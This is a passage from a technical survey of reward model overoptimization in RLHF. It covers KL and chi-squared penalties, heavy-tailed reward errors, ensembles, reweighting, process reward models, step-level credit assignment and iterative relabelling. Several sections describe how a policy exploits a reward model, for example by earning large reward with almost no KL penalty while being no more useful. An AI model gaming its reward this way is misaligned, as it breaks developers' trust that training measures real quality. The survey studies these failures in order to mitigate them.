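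The decline also occurs without a separate reward model. Rafailov et al. (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found a similar decline at large KL divergences in methods that train the policy directly on the labelled pairs. It often began before training had completed one pass through the dataset.

### Keeping the policy close

The KL penalty is the most common remedy that needs no new labels. In the three-answer example, suppose the reference policy gives the answers in the same proportions as the data. The best policy under the penalty reweights each answer by $\exp(r/\beta)$. It gives the wrong answer 4% of the time with $\beta=0.25$, 23% with $\beta=0.1$ and 88% with $\beta=0.05$. The correct answers are all equally good in this example, so all three policies are worse than the reference. In practice, a policy can usually improve by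 moving away from the reference, but the developer has to guess how far it should move.

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty had a similar effect to stopping training early. At a given distance from the initial policy, the gold score was the same with or without the penalty. They warned that this result could depend heavily on the training settings.

The penalty can also fail completely if the errors are extreme enough. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, study heavy-tailed errors, whose probability falls more slowly than exponentially as their size grows. Suppose the reference policy gives an answer scoring above $t$ with probability $1/t^2$. A new policy could give such answers with probability $10/t$ and otherwise behave as before. Its average score rises by about 10 or more. The KL divergence is about 0.08 for $t=1{,}000$ and about 0.00015 for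 $t=1{,}000{,}000$. The policy can therefore get a large reward with almost no KL penalty while being no more useful than the reference.

If the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, weakening the penalty can instead raise true quality without limit. Kwa and colleagues found that the scores of two public reward models looked mostly light-tailed. They also used an automated search to find high-scoring token sequences. Giving the best of these 1% of the time would have added only about 0.02 to the average reward, with a KL divergence of 13. But Gao and colleagues saw true quality fall, which shouldn't happen with light-tailed, independent errors. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors are not independent of true quality. They clearly aren't in the three-answer example, where the only overrated answer is the bad one.

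Changing the penalty can help. Huang and colleagues replace the KL divergence with the chi-squared divergence, which penalizes large density ratios more heavily. An answer's density ratio then grows in proportion to its score instead of exponentially. With $\beta=0.05$, the policy in the example gives the wrong answer about 8% of the time instead of 88%, although the same $\beta$ doesn't make the two penalties equally strong.

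Huang and colleagues prove that this method achieves the best possible regret up to a constant factor, and that drawing more samples can't push its performance below a guaranteed level. On grade-school maths problems, best-of-n first improved and then got worse as n grew, while their method stayed roughly level at large n. The ideal penalty strength depends on the reward model's error and the coverage of good answers, and a developer usually knows neither.

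### Using disagreement and unusual answers as warnings

An ensemble is a set of reward models trained on the same labels but differing in something else, such as their random starting parameters. Christiano and colleagues used disagreement between the models to help choose which clips to label, but disagreement can also lower a score. If three models score the confident wrong answer at 1.3, 0.7 and 0.4, the mean is 0.8 and the minimum is 0.4. Both are below the scores of the correct answers if all three models score those between 0.9 and 1.0.

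Taking the minimum is a form of pessimism, which means assuming the worst about answers whose quality is uncertain. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) proves that correctly applied pessimism beats best-of-n in a simple model where the reward is a linear function of normally distributed answers.

Ensembles can't catch a mistake that all the models share. If the scores were 1.3, 1.2 and 1.1, the wrong answer would still win under either rule. Shared mistakes are likely when every model learns from the same data, since they may all learn to score longer answers higher. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) found that ensembles reduced reward hacking but didn't eliminate it. Running several reward models also takes more compute.

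Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, use the internal representation of a single reward model to detect answers that exploit it. They train the model to keep only the information about an answer that helps predict which answer people prefer. In its internal representation, answers that exploit the model tend to lie far from those of the initial policy, so the method penalises that distance. They report consistently higher win rates than with a standard reward model, with GPT-4 as the judge. However, the method could also penalise answers that are better but very different from the initial policy's.

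### Reweighting the old labels

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, keep the old comparisons but change how much each one counts. If the policy has become more likely to give both answers in a pair, that pair should matter more. They refit the reward model with each comparison's loss multiplied by

$$w=\frac{\pi(y_w)\,\pi(y_l)}{D(y_w)\,D(y_l)}$$

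where $y_w$ is the preferred answer, $y_l$ is the rejected one, and $D$ is now the policy that wrote the labelled answers. With enough data, the weighted average loss on the old pairs equals the average loss on pairs from the current policy. This helps when the reward model is too simple to be accurate everywhere, because the weights make it spend its limited capacity on the answers the policy now gives. In a two-dimensional toy task with a very small reward network, ordinary training stalled while three rounds of reweighting came close to the best policy.

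For language models, they trained the policy on 100,000 samples, refitted the reward model with the weights, and repeated. They used a public reward model with 8 billion parameters to produce the labels and evaluate the results. On a summarisation task with a 1-billion-parameter policy, the win rate against reference summaries rose from 62.9% with standard training to 73.6%, averaged over three random seeds. On a chatbot task, the gains were only about three or four percentage points.

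The number of labels was the same for both methods, but reweighting wasn't the only change. After each round, Ackermann and colleagues also moved the reference for the KL penalty from the initial policy to the latest one, and reset the network that estimates expected reward. They tested these changes separately with one random seed:

| Training method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Standard | 59.6% |
| Standard, with the reset | 60.0% |
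| Standard, with the moved KL reference | 67.5% |
| Full method, three rounds | 71.7% |

Moving the reference gave about two thirds of the improvement without any reweighting. Weakening the KL penalty in standard training also helped, though less than the full method. The reweighting in the language experiments was also very mild. To stop a few comparisons from dominating, the researchers raised the weights to the power 0.001, which turns a weight of one million into 1.014. The experiments are therefore better evidence for the full method than for reweighting alone.

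The three-answer example shows why the researchers had to control the weights. Suppose the policy now gives the confident wrong answer half the time and each of the two correct ones a quarter of the time. Among 10,000 randomly drawn pairs, about 200 contain exactly one wrong answer and about one contains two. That single pair gets a weight of 50 × 50 = 2,500, a quarter of the dataset's total weight, so mislabelling it could do a lot of damage to the reward model. The researchers' bound on the reward model's excess loss grows in proportion to the largest possible weight, so when the policy has moved far, the same guarantee requires many more old labels.

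Language models give every possible answer some probability, so the weights are always defined, but a finite dataset can miss answers that the trained policy often gives. Suppose the initial policy gave a certain answer one time in a billion, and the trained policy gives it half the time. The chance that 10,000 comparisons include it is about 1 in 50,000. If it is missing, no term in the weighted loss contains its score, whatever the weights. Its score then depends entirely on how the reward model generalises from other answers, which may be why the policy came to favour it. Correcting the score requires a label on that answer or a similar one, which is the argument for refitting the reward model on the policy's own rollouts.

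## Working out which steps deserve credit

A developer can tell from a label on one of the policy's rollouts that the reward model overrated the rollout, but not which step went wrong. If a ten-step solution to a maths problem fails because of one mistake, training on the result alone makes all ten steps less likely. The good steps also appear in successful solutions, so the penalties on them eventually average out, but that can take many rollouts. A process reward model can speed this up by scoring each step, if its developers have a source of step scores. Bilevel methods must also trace the policy's performance back to the reward model's parameters, which is a separate credit-assignment problem.

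### What a total leaves open

Suppose a task has two steps. The policy chooses $a$ or $d$, then $b$ or $c$, and the same letters stand for the unknown reward of each choice. Labellers have given the total reward of three rollouts:

$$a+b=1\qquad a+c=0\qquad d+b=1$$

These totals fit the rewards $(a,b,c,d)=(0,1,0,0)$, where $b$ gets all the credit and $c$ is harmless, but they also fit $(1,0,-1,1)$, where $b$ gets no credit and $c$ is harmful. Labelling more totals can't show which rewards are right, because adding any number to $a$ and $d$ and subtracting it from $b$ and $c$ leaves every total the same.

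The totals still determine the reward for the unlabelled rollout $d+c$, which is $(d+b)+(a+c)-(a+b)=0$ in both solutions. Both also score $b$ one point above $c$ and give $a$ and $d$ the same score, so a policy trained on either set of rewards would learn to choose $b$. The disagreement between the two sets of rewards matters when someone uses a step's score on its own, for example to find the first mistake in a solution or to rank solutions by their worst step.

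Whether the labels determine if an unlabeled rollout is good depends on which rollouts have labels. If the only labels are $a+b=1$ and $d+c=0$, then $(a,b,c,d)=(0,1,0,0)$ and $(1,0,0,0)$ both fit, but the first gives $a+c=0$ and the second gives $a+c=1$.

### Labelling each step

The direct solution is to have people judge every reasoning step. Lightman and colleagues did this in 2023 for solutions to maths problems, and trained a verifier to predict the judgements. According to *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), this improved performance by about 8% compared with training on final answers. But each solution came with several human judgements instead of one automatic check, so the comparison didn't hold the amount of labelling fixed.

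Monte Carlo labelling uses repeated attempts instead of human annotators to label each step. A language model completes a partial solution ending at that step several times, and a program checks how many of the continuations reach the right answer. The soft rule labels the step with the fraction of continuations that succeed. The hard rule marks the step as good if any continuation succeeds.

The hard rule can mislabel both correct and wrong steps. Suppose a step is correct, and the model solves the problem in 30% of its continuations from there. All eight continuations fail with probability $0.7^8$, so the rule marks this correct step as wrong 5.8% of the time. Now suppose a step is wrong, but the model corrects the mistake in 10% of its continuations. At least one of eight succeeds with probability $1-0.9^8$, so the rule marks this wrong step as good 57% of the time. Using more continuations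 makes the rule less likely to reject correct steps but more likely to accept wrong ones.

| Step | Success rate of a continuation | Marked good with 8 continuations | Marked good with 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 30% | 94% | 99.7% |
| Correct, on a very hard problem | 5% | 34% | 56% |
| Wrong but sometimes repaired | 10% | 57% | 81% |

The soft rule doesn't become more lenient as the number of continuations grows, but it still gives the wrong step in the table a higher average label than the correct step on the very hard problem.

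Monte Carlo labels also take a lot of computation. Sampling eight continuations from each step of a ten-step solution adds 80 rollouts. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, estimate that a process reward model built this way takes 38.8 times as much computation as an outcome reward model.

### Labels that depend on who continues

The success rate from a step depends on which model finishes the solution, even though the step's correctness doesn't. In *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared hard Monte Carlo labels with human labels from PRM800K, a public dataset from Lightman and colleagues. With seven models from the Qwen family, the two sets of labels agreed on 61.0% to 66.5% of steps. Larger models weren't better. The 32-billion-parameter model reached 63.1%, while two 1.5-billion-parameter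 maths models reached 65.5% and 66.5%.

To catch repaired mistakes, Xie and colleagues had another language model judge the successful continuations. If a continuation explicitly corrected the step, they counted that continuation as a failure. With a 7-billion-parameter judge, agreement with the human labels rose to between 66.7% and 69.3%.

They then trained process reward models from the same starting model on the same 128,000 rollouts, and tested them on ProcessBench, a benchmark of maths solutions in which people marked the first error. Its F1 score is the harmonic mean of the accuracy in locating the first error in flawed solutions and the accuracy in recognising error-free ones. The model trained on plain Monte Carlo labels scored 30.4 on average. On grade-school problems, it recognised 93% of the error-free solutions but located the first error in only 33% of the flawed ones, as expected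 if many wrong steps had been marked as good. The judge's corrections raised the average score to 44.3. Repeatedly replacing labels that differed strongly from the reward model's predictions raised it to 57.4.

The gain was smaller when the models chose the best of eight answers. Accuracy was 71.5% with the plain labels and 75.9% with the full method, but taking the most common of the eight answers gave 75.8%. Part of the improvement in the labels came from the extra judge, which added information that the continuations didn't contain.

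*SCAN* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2025) examined where labelling errors occur. When the model continuing a solution rarely solved the problem, it tended to fail even from correct steps, so the labels placed the first error too early. A strong maths model placed errors too late mainly on problems it usually solved, where it could recover from a wrong step. *SCAN* therefore divides the model's success rate after a step by its success rate from the beginning of the problem, and caps the result at 1. If the model succeeds 30% of the time from both points, the label is 1. If it succeeds 90% of the time from the beginning but 30% after the step, the label is 0.33. *SCAN* uses these adjusted labels around and after the first apparent error, and keeps the hard rule for earlier steps.

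A larger dataset doesn't necessarily fix the noise. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models*, studied 565,096 rollouts on visual reasoning problems, with hard labels from 16 continuations per step. They trained on different quarters of the data:

| Quarter of the data | Steps marked wrong | Average success rate after a step |
|---|---|---|
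| Random | 3.6% | 86% |
| Lowest success rates | 12.6% | 60% |
| As many rollouts as possible with both good and bad steps | 11.0% | 72% |

The mixed rollouts produced the best reward model, and the random quarter produced the worst. Training on more errors helped, but steps that the rule marked as good after only a few successes out of 16 acted much like mislabelled errors. When Li and colleagues selected rollouts that mixed good and bad steps and whose good steps had high success rates, a tenth of the data worked as well as the full dataset.

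### Step scores from outcome labels

An outcome label can also train step scores without any continuations. *AutoPSV* (2024) trains a verifier to predict, from each partial solution, whether the final answer will be right. It marks the first error at the step where the prediction falls by more than a chosen relative threshold. A fall from 0.8 to 0.4, for example, is a relative change of −50%. These labels train a process reward model, but they can be no better than the verifier's predictions for unfinished solutions.

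Yuan and colleagues need no step labels at all. They build an outcome reward model from two language models, a trainable one $\pi_\phi$ and a frozen reference $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. Leaving out the prompt, the reward for an answer $y$ is

$$r_\phi(y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\phi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}=\sum_t\beta\log\frac{\pi_\phi(y_t\mid y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid y_{<t})}$$

where $y_t$ is token $t$ and $y_{<t}$ is everything before it. The two expressions are equal because a language model's probability for an answer is the product of its probabilities for the tokens, and the logarithm turns the product into a sum. Each term is the implicit process reward of one token, and a step's reward is the sum over its tokens. Training needs only a label for the whole answer. One option is the pointwise loss for classifiers.

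Suppose an answer has two steps and $\beta=1$. The trained model gives the first step a probability of 0.4 and the reference gives it 0.2, so its reward is $\log(0.4/0.2)=0.69$. For the second step, the probabilities are 0.1 and 0.4, so the reward is $\log(0.1/0.4)=-1.39$. The total is −0.69, and applying the sigmoid function gives a 33% chance that the answer is right. Only the second step lowers the total, because the trained model gives it a lower probability than the reference does.

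The running total also has a meaning. Let $q_t$ be the sum of the rewards up to token $t$, and suppose the reference model finishes the answer from there. Averaging $e^{r_\phi(y)/\beta}$ over its possible endings gives

$$\sum_{\text{endings}}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\text{ending}\mid y_{\le t})\,\frac{\pi_\phi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}=\frac{\pi_\phi(y_{\le t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_{\le t})}=e^{q_t/\beta}$$

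because the probabilities that $\pi_\phi$ gives to all possible endings add up to one. So $q_t$ is a kind of average of the final reward over the reference model's continuations. Yuan and colleagues prove that it lies between the ordinary average, which matches the soft rule, and the maximum, which matches the hard one. If one continuation in ten earns a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0, these limits are 0.1 and 1, and $q_t$ is 0.16 with $\beta=1$ and 0.46 with $\beta=0.25$. The result still depends on which model does the continuing. The final reward in the formula is also the trained model's own estimate, so if that is wrong, the step scores will be too.

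The formula removes the ambiguity in the two-step example. Suppose the reference model picks each option half the time and $\beta=1$. The trained model's probabilities must add up to one at each step, so if $b$ is one point above $c$ and $a$ equals $d$, the only possible rewards are $(a,b,c,d)=(0,\,0.38,\,-0.62,\,0)$. Every total is 0.62 lower than its label, which doesn't matter in pairwise training. Giving no credit to a choice between equally good options is sensible, but it follows from how the formula is written, not from evidence about individual steps.

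Yuan and colleagues trained their models on eight solutions to each of 33,000 maths problems. The models were better at selecting among sampled answers than the researchers' own version of Math-Shepherd, a Monte Carlo method. Adding Math-Shepherd's step labels to the training did not improve them further. PRIME uses the same formula but keeps updating the reward model while the policy trains.

### Learning where the error is

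Adding up step rewards suits tasks where good and bad steps can offset each other. A proof is different, since one invalid step is enough to ruin it. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, build this into a method called learnable credit assignment. Their model reads a solution and outputs, after each step $t$, the probability $p_t$ that the solution contains an error so far. It combines these into one prediction for the whole solution:

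$$\hat p=\sum_t w_t\,p_t\qquad w_t=\frac{e^{p_t/\alpha}}{\sum_j e^{p_j/\alpha}}$$

The steps with the highest error probabilities get the largest weights, and the temperature $\alpha$ controls how much larger. The training loss compares $\hat p$ with whether the final answer was wrong.

Taking the highest $p_t$ would follow the weakest-link idea more closely, but it failed in practice. The text up to the last step contains the whole solution, so the model learned to judge only that text and gave meaningless scores to every earlier step. The weighted sum gives every step some weight, so the model has to learn a useful score for each one.

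Choosing $\alpha$ involves a trade-off. Suppose the first error in a ten-step solution comes at step 8, and the model correctly gives 0 to the first seven steps and 1 to the last three. With $\alpha=0.2$, $\hat p$ is 0.98. With $\alpha=1$, it is 0.54 even though every step score is correct, so the loss pushes the model to raise its scores for the correct early steps. Jia, Fang and colleagues prove that minimising the expected loss recovers the true step labels if $\alpha$ is small enough, under a mild condition on how often correct partial solutions appear in wrong ones. But a very small $\alpha$ puts nearly all the weight on one step, so the model learns little from the others.

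They trained on solutions from the Math-Shepherd dataset and used only whether each final answer was right. These are the average F1 scores on ProcessBench:

| Method | Starting model with 3 billion parameters | Starting model with 7 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Learnable credit assignment | 37.6 | 40.2 |
| PQM, which ranks steps by estimated success rate | 30.2 | 38.1 |
| Implicit process reward | 30.9 | 32.5 |
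| SCAN | 25.9 | 29.1 |
| Math-Shepherd labels | 21.8 | 27.8 |

The lead with the larger model is small. The researchers also used one of the four parts of ProcessBench to choose $\alpha=1$. Without that part, the lead over PQM is about one point, and PQM does better on the two hardest parts. Ding and colleagues report a score of 59.1 for their own best model, far above the 29.1 in this comparison, so the training data probably matter at least as much as the method.

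The methods also ranked differently at finding errors than at choosing answers. When each 7-billion-parameter reward model picked from 8, 32 or 64 sampled answers, learnable credit assignment averaged 55.2%, Math-Shepherd 53.8% and the implicit process reward 49.6%. Taking the most common answer gave 50.2%. The implicit reward beat Math-Shepherd in Yuan and colleagues' experiments but not in this comparison, which used a different starting model and different training problems.

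In a cleaner test, Jia, Fang and colleagues used PRM800K and marked a solution as wrong if the human labellers had found an error in it. With $\alpha=0.2$, a model trained on these whole-solution labels came close to one trained on all the step labels. With ordinary outcome labels, the method does worse than reward models trained on human step labels, so part of that gap may come from using the final answer as the label, because a solution can reach the right answer through faulty reasoning.

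### When labels on whole rollouts are enough

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove that labels giving only each rollout's total reward can be enough to train a good policy when that total is the sum of the step rewards. Their method splits a fixed set of rollouts in half. On one half, it fits a step reward $\hat r$ whose sum over each rollout is as close as possible to the labelled total. It then uses $\hat r$ to fill in the missing step rewards in the other half, and runs any algorithm that learns a policy from recorded steps and rewards on that half.

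If $J(\pi)$ is the true expected return of a policy and $J_{\hat r}(\pi)$ is its expected return under the fitted reward, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

$$|J_{\hat r}(\pi)-J(\pi)|\;\lesssim\;H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C_{\mathrm{sa}}\,\log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{n}}$$

where $H$ is the number of steps, $n$ is the number of labelled rollouts and $|\mathcal R|$ is the number of candidate reward functions, one of which must be the true one. The symbol $\lesssim$ hides a constant factor. $C_{\mathrm{sa}}$ measures coverage. It is the largest ratio between how often the policy $\pi$ reaches a state and takes a certain action there, and how often the policy that produced the data does.

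The error depends on the ratio for individual steps, $C_{\mathrm{sa}}$, rather than the ratio for whole rollouts, which can be far larger. Suppose a task has 20 steps with two options each. The old policy chose at random and the new one always takes the left option. Each left option is twice as common under the new policy, so $C_{\mathrm{sa}}=2$, but the all-left rollout is $2^{20}$ times as common, or about a million. The per-step ratio is enough because the labelled rollouts show each option in many combinations, just as three totals were enough to predict the fourth in the two-step example.

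This advantage relies on different rollouts passing through the same states, as when a robot reaches the same position by different routes. In text generation, however, the state is all the text so far, so the last state and action together are the entire answer, and $C_{\mathrm{sa}}$ is as large as the ratio for whole rollouts. Good results for language models therefore depend on the reward model generalising between similar texts, which this measure of coverage doesn't capture.

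Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, work out how many more rollouts are needed when the individual steps aren't labelled. They let each step's reward range from 0 to 1, whereas Jia, Rakhlin and Xie scale the total to that range, so the powers of $H$ in the two results aren't comparable. Ignoring constants and logarithms, about $C_{\mathrm{sa}}H^4/\varepsilon^2$ labelled rollouts are enough to get within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy's return. Some tasks need $H^4/\varepsilon^2$ rollouts even when coverage is good and the policy's actions have fully predictable effects. The corresponding lower bound with a label at every step is $H^3/\varepsilon^2$. Whole-rollout labels therefore require $H$ times as many rollouts, or ten times as many for a ten-step task. But each rollout needs one label instead of ten, so the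 number of labels would be about the same.

The main result of Jia, Rakhlin and Xie requires data that cover every policy the algorithm might return, whereas Ren and Xie require only that the data cover the best policy, because their algorithm is pessimistic. Ren and Xie also extend their result to comparisons between two rollouts, with extra constants that depend on the preference model.

This changes if a rollout succeeds only when every step does. If there are 20 switches, each with one right setting, and the label shows only whether all 20 are right, random attempts almost always fail, and a failure doesn't show which switches were wrong. With a label for each switch, one attempt would reveal the whole solution. Ren and Xie prove that, in the worst case, getting within 1/8 of the best success rate takes at least $2^{H-2}$ rollouts for $H$ steps, which is 262,144 for 20 steps and 268 million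 for 30. This bound holds even though $C_{\mathrm{sa}}$ is at most 2.

Maths solutions have the same all-or-nothing structure, but learnable credit assignment still gets useful step scores from outcome labels. The worst case is probably unrepresentative of maths, because the labelled solutions include many successes and many errors recur across problems. It matters more for new tasks that the policy almost never completes.

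Developers who have step-level success rates still have to turn them into rewards. The Q-value of a step is the expected final result if a given policy continues from there, which is what a soft Monte Carlo label estimates. The advantage is the Q-value minus the expected result before the step. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie prove that any policy's advantage can serve as a reward that leads to the best policy, but that Q-values may not. For example, suppose the expected score at the start of a two-step task is 0.3. One route raises it to 0.4 and then to 1.0, while another raises it to 0.6 and then to 0.9. The Q-values add up to 1.4 for the first route and 1.5 for the second, so they favor the second route even though it ends with a lower score. The advantages add up to 0.7 and 0.6, so they favor the first.

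### Judging long rollouts with tools

The evidence on maths comes from fairly short solutions with a known answer. An agent that books flights or searches databases may take dozens of actions, and one bad action can spoil the rest. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) introduces Plan-RewardBench, a set of 1,171 pairs of tool-using rollouts. An evaluator sees the user's requests, the available tools and everything the agent did, then picks the better rollout. Many of the worse rollouts are near misses, such as a plan that ignores a change the user made halfway through.

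The best evaluator, the general language model Qwen-Plus, chose correctly 70.0% of the time, where guessing would get 50%. A 70-billion-parameter reward model that gives each rollout a single score reached 69.2%. No evaluator was best at everything. GPT-5 did best at judging whether an agent had properly refused a harmful request, with 84.8%, while the single-score reward models got between 49% and 59%. That part of the benchmark has only 51 pairs. The evaluation also didn't include the strongest models of late 2026.

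The mistakes often came from crediting the wrong steps. Evaluators rewarded agents for repeating a failed tool call unchanged and for calling tools the task didn't need. In long conversations, a series of helpful actions could lead evaluators to miss a safety violation at the end. Accuracy dropped sharply on inputs longer than 32,000 tokens, and several evaluators did worse than guessing. But no single rollout in the benchmark reaches 30,000 tokens, so that result probably comes from a small number of pairs.

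Panels of three language models produced most of the benchmark's labels. Two people independently judged 291 of the pairs and agreed well with each other. Their Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was between 0.71 and 0.86 depending on the type of task.

These evaluators judge a rollout as a whole. Monte Carlo step labels are hard to get for agents because an agent can't take back a sent email and try again seven more times. Oh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training*, instead compare an agent's model after reinforcement learning with an earlier version of the same model. Their score for an action $a$ in state $s$, which they call the progress advantage, uses the same kind of ratio as the implicit process reward:

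$$A(s,a)=Q(s,a)-V(s)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid s)}$$

Here $\pi^*$ is the best policy under a KL penalty, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference policy in that penalty, and $V(s)$ is the value of the state before the action. The formula follows from the exact solution for KL-penalised training. When more steps follow the action, $Q$ replaces the reward, and $V$ comes from rescaling the probabilities to add up to one.

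When tools or users respond unpredictably, the ratio can't recover a step's reward, but the advantage doesn't depend on recovering it. Suppose the agent's value is 0.5 before it searches for a flight. Half the time the search finds a seat and the value rises to 0.9. Otherwise the value falls to 0.3. The search's Q-value is the average of the two, 0.6, so its advantage is 0.1 whether or not it finds a seat, and the agent gets no credit for luck.

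In the main test, an agent made eight attempts at each task and the score chose one. These are the average success rates on four benchmarks, which include online shopping and airline customer service:

| How the attempt was chosen | Gemma 4, 4 billion parameters | Qwen 3.5, 9 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 33.1% | 54.7% |
| By the best separately trained reward model | 33.6% | 54.9% |
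| By progress advantage | 38.8% | 62.1% |
| Perfectly | 45.4% | 67.5% |

Most of the gain came from the shopping and airline tasks. On a third benchmark the method did no better than a single attempt always taking the most likely token, and on the fourth it did slightly worse. For each task, Oh and colleagues picked the best way to combine the token scores, though they report that one fixed rule still beat the alternatives.

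They also tested whether the score could predict which attempts would succeed. On 50 airline tasks, the score did better than a Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge for three of the four agents. On 114 retail tasks, Sonnet did better for three of the four, usually by a wide margin.

The theory assumes that the trained policy is optimal and that the earlier version is the exact reference model used to train it. Companies rarely publish enough to check either assumption, so Oh and colleagues trained a small model on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. With the true reference, progress advantage picked a successful rollout from 128 in each of the 64 test cases. With the original base model as the reference, which is often the only one available to outsiders, it beat random choice by only 4.1 percentage points.

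## Collecting new labels on the policy's own rollouts

A reward model that assigns credit correctly on the labelled rollouts can still give the wrong reward to behaviour the policy learns later. The most direct remedy is to keep labelling. Developers take some of the policy's recent rollouts, have people compare them, and refit the reward model before the policy changes much more. Each round takes human time and changes the reward the policy is training on.

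### The refitting loop

Christiano and colleagues ran three processes in parallel. The first collected rollouts and trained the policy on the current reward model's scores. The second cut pairs of short clips from those rollouts and sent them to a person to compare. The third fitted the reward model to all the comparisons so far and passed the new version to the first process. No process waited for another, so the policy kept training with the old reward model while people labelled.

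Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, set the loop out as a sequence of steps:

1. An expert plays the game, and the policy learns to imitate the expert.
2. The policy plays, an annotator compares 500 pairs of clips from its games, and the researchers fit the first reward model.
3. The policy trains for a fixed number of steps on the reward model's scores.
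4. The researchers draw random pairs of clips from the new games, and the annotator compares them.
5. The reward model trains on a buffer that holds every comparison so far, and the loop returns to step 3.

The full schedule adds 6,300 comparisons to the first 500, with fewer in each round as training goes on. Each comparison shows two 25-step clips, so the annotator sees at most 340,000 steps, or 0.7% of the 50 million that the policy plays. In most runs, the annotator was a program that looked up the game's real score.

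The policy in these experiments learned partly from stored experience, which did not include rewards. Whenever the policy trained on an old step, the current reward model scored that step again. Refitting the reward model therefore updated the scores of past play as well as new play.

Choosing informative pairs proved difficult. Christiano and colleagues picked clips on which several reward models disagreed, but this worsened performance on some tasks. Ibarz and colleagues found that this method worked no better than picking at random and slowed down the refits.

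### Why fresh labels should help

In the earlier example, the reward model overrated a confident wrong answer that made up 1% of the labelled data. About 2% of random pairs from that data compare the wrong answer with a correct one. Suppose the policy now gives the wrong answer half the time. Half of new pairs then make that comparison, so 100 new labels include about as many comparisons that correct the mistake as 2,500 old ones would.

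The advantage disappears if the developer waits too long to collect new labels. Once the policy gives the wrong answer 99% of the time, the share of useful pairs falls back to 2%, and if the policy always gives the wrong answer, the share is zero. The developer can avoid this by pairing new answers with old ones or by labelling each answer separately as right or wrong.

The theory behind the loop comes from imitation learning. A driving policy trained only on recordings of a good driver has no examples of recovering after drifting towards the kerb. In 2011, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell proposed DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. The learner drives, the expert labels each situation the learner reached with the right action, and the learner retrains on these labels and all earlier ones.

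The same idea applies to reward models. Let $\ell_i(r)$ be the average loss of reward model $r$ on the labelled rollouts from round $i$. After $N$ rounds, the refit chooses

$$r_{N+1}=\arg\min_r\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell_i(r)$$

Online learning theory treats each round as a new test that may depend on everything the learner did before. For suitable losses, such as strongly convex ones, which have a single minimum and curve upwards around it, the theory guarantees that

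$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell_i(r_i)\;\le\;\min_r\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell_i(r)+\rho_N$$

where $\rho_N$ shrinks towards zero as the rounds go on. The left side is the average loss of each reward model on rollouts from the policy that it trained. So at least one reward model in the sequence predicts the labels on its own policy's rollouts almost as well as the best single reward model would across all the rounds.

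Neural networks don't have convex losses, so the guarantee is only a guide. It also doesn't cover answers that the policy never gives. A reward model can score a mediocre answer correctly but underrate a much better one. If the policy always gives the mediocre answer, no rollout will expose the error.

Ibarz and colleagues found that in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, two games that require a lot of exploration, the policy made no progress from comparisons alone because the annotator could see too little difference between samples of its play. In a third game, Q\*bert, a policy that began by imitating an expert did better with 1,100 comparisons than a policy without demonstrations did with 6,800.

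### How many mistakes a verifier has to make

In *Verify to Amplify*, Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2026) prove results of this kind for verifiers that read a solution step by step and name the first wrong step. They distinguish soundness mistakes, where the verifier accepts a wrong step, from completeness mistakes, where it rejects a correct one. After each solution, the verifier learns where the first error actually was and updates itself.

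Suppose there are 1,024 candidate verifiers and one of them is always right. If the learner follows the majority of the candidates that have made no mistakes so far, every mistake eliminates at least half of them, so it can make at most 10. A learner that must never accept a wrong step has to reject whenever any remaining candidate objects. Each unnecessary rejection may then eliminate only one candidate. Allowing even one soundness mistake makes a large difference to the guarantee:

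| Soundness mistakes allowed | Upper limit on mistakes of both kinds |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,023 |
| 1 | 44 |
| 2 | 18 |
| 9 or more | 10 |

These limits hold for any sequence of solutions, including those from a policy that changes in response to the verifier, while guarantees for a fixed dataset get weaker as the policy moves away from it. However, the limits assume that one candidate is perfect and that the labels are always right.

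Balcan and colleagues also prove that it matters which verifier was used to collect the rollouts. They construct a solver that proposes steps to a verifier and, after the verifier wrongly rejects a correct step, often proposes a particular faulty one. A perfect verifier never wrongly rejects a correct step, so rollouts collected with it almost never contain the faulty step. A verifier trained on those rollouts wrongly rejects a few correct steps. The solver then often proposes the faulty step, for which the verifier had no label in training.

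A verifier is learned from $m$ recordings and chosen from a set of candidate verifiers with VC dimension $d$, which is the largest number of examples that the candidates can label in every possible way. The verifier must either reject correct steps at a substantial constant rate or accept wrong steps at a rate of at least about $d/m$. Training on sessions the verifier took part in can reduce the rate of accepting wrong steps to about $1/m$. For $d=100$ and $m=10{,}000$, that rate is 0.01% instead of 1%, ignoring constants and logarithms.

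The interactive verifier still rejects correct steps at a rate of about $d/m$, so its advantage is mainly that it makes the less harmful kind of error. Balcan and colleagues point out that, in earlier theory, interaction gave no advantage when all errors counted equally. Their proof also keeps the solver's parameters fixed, so the solver can react to the verifier within a problem but is not trained by reinforcement learning.

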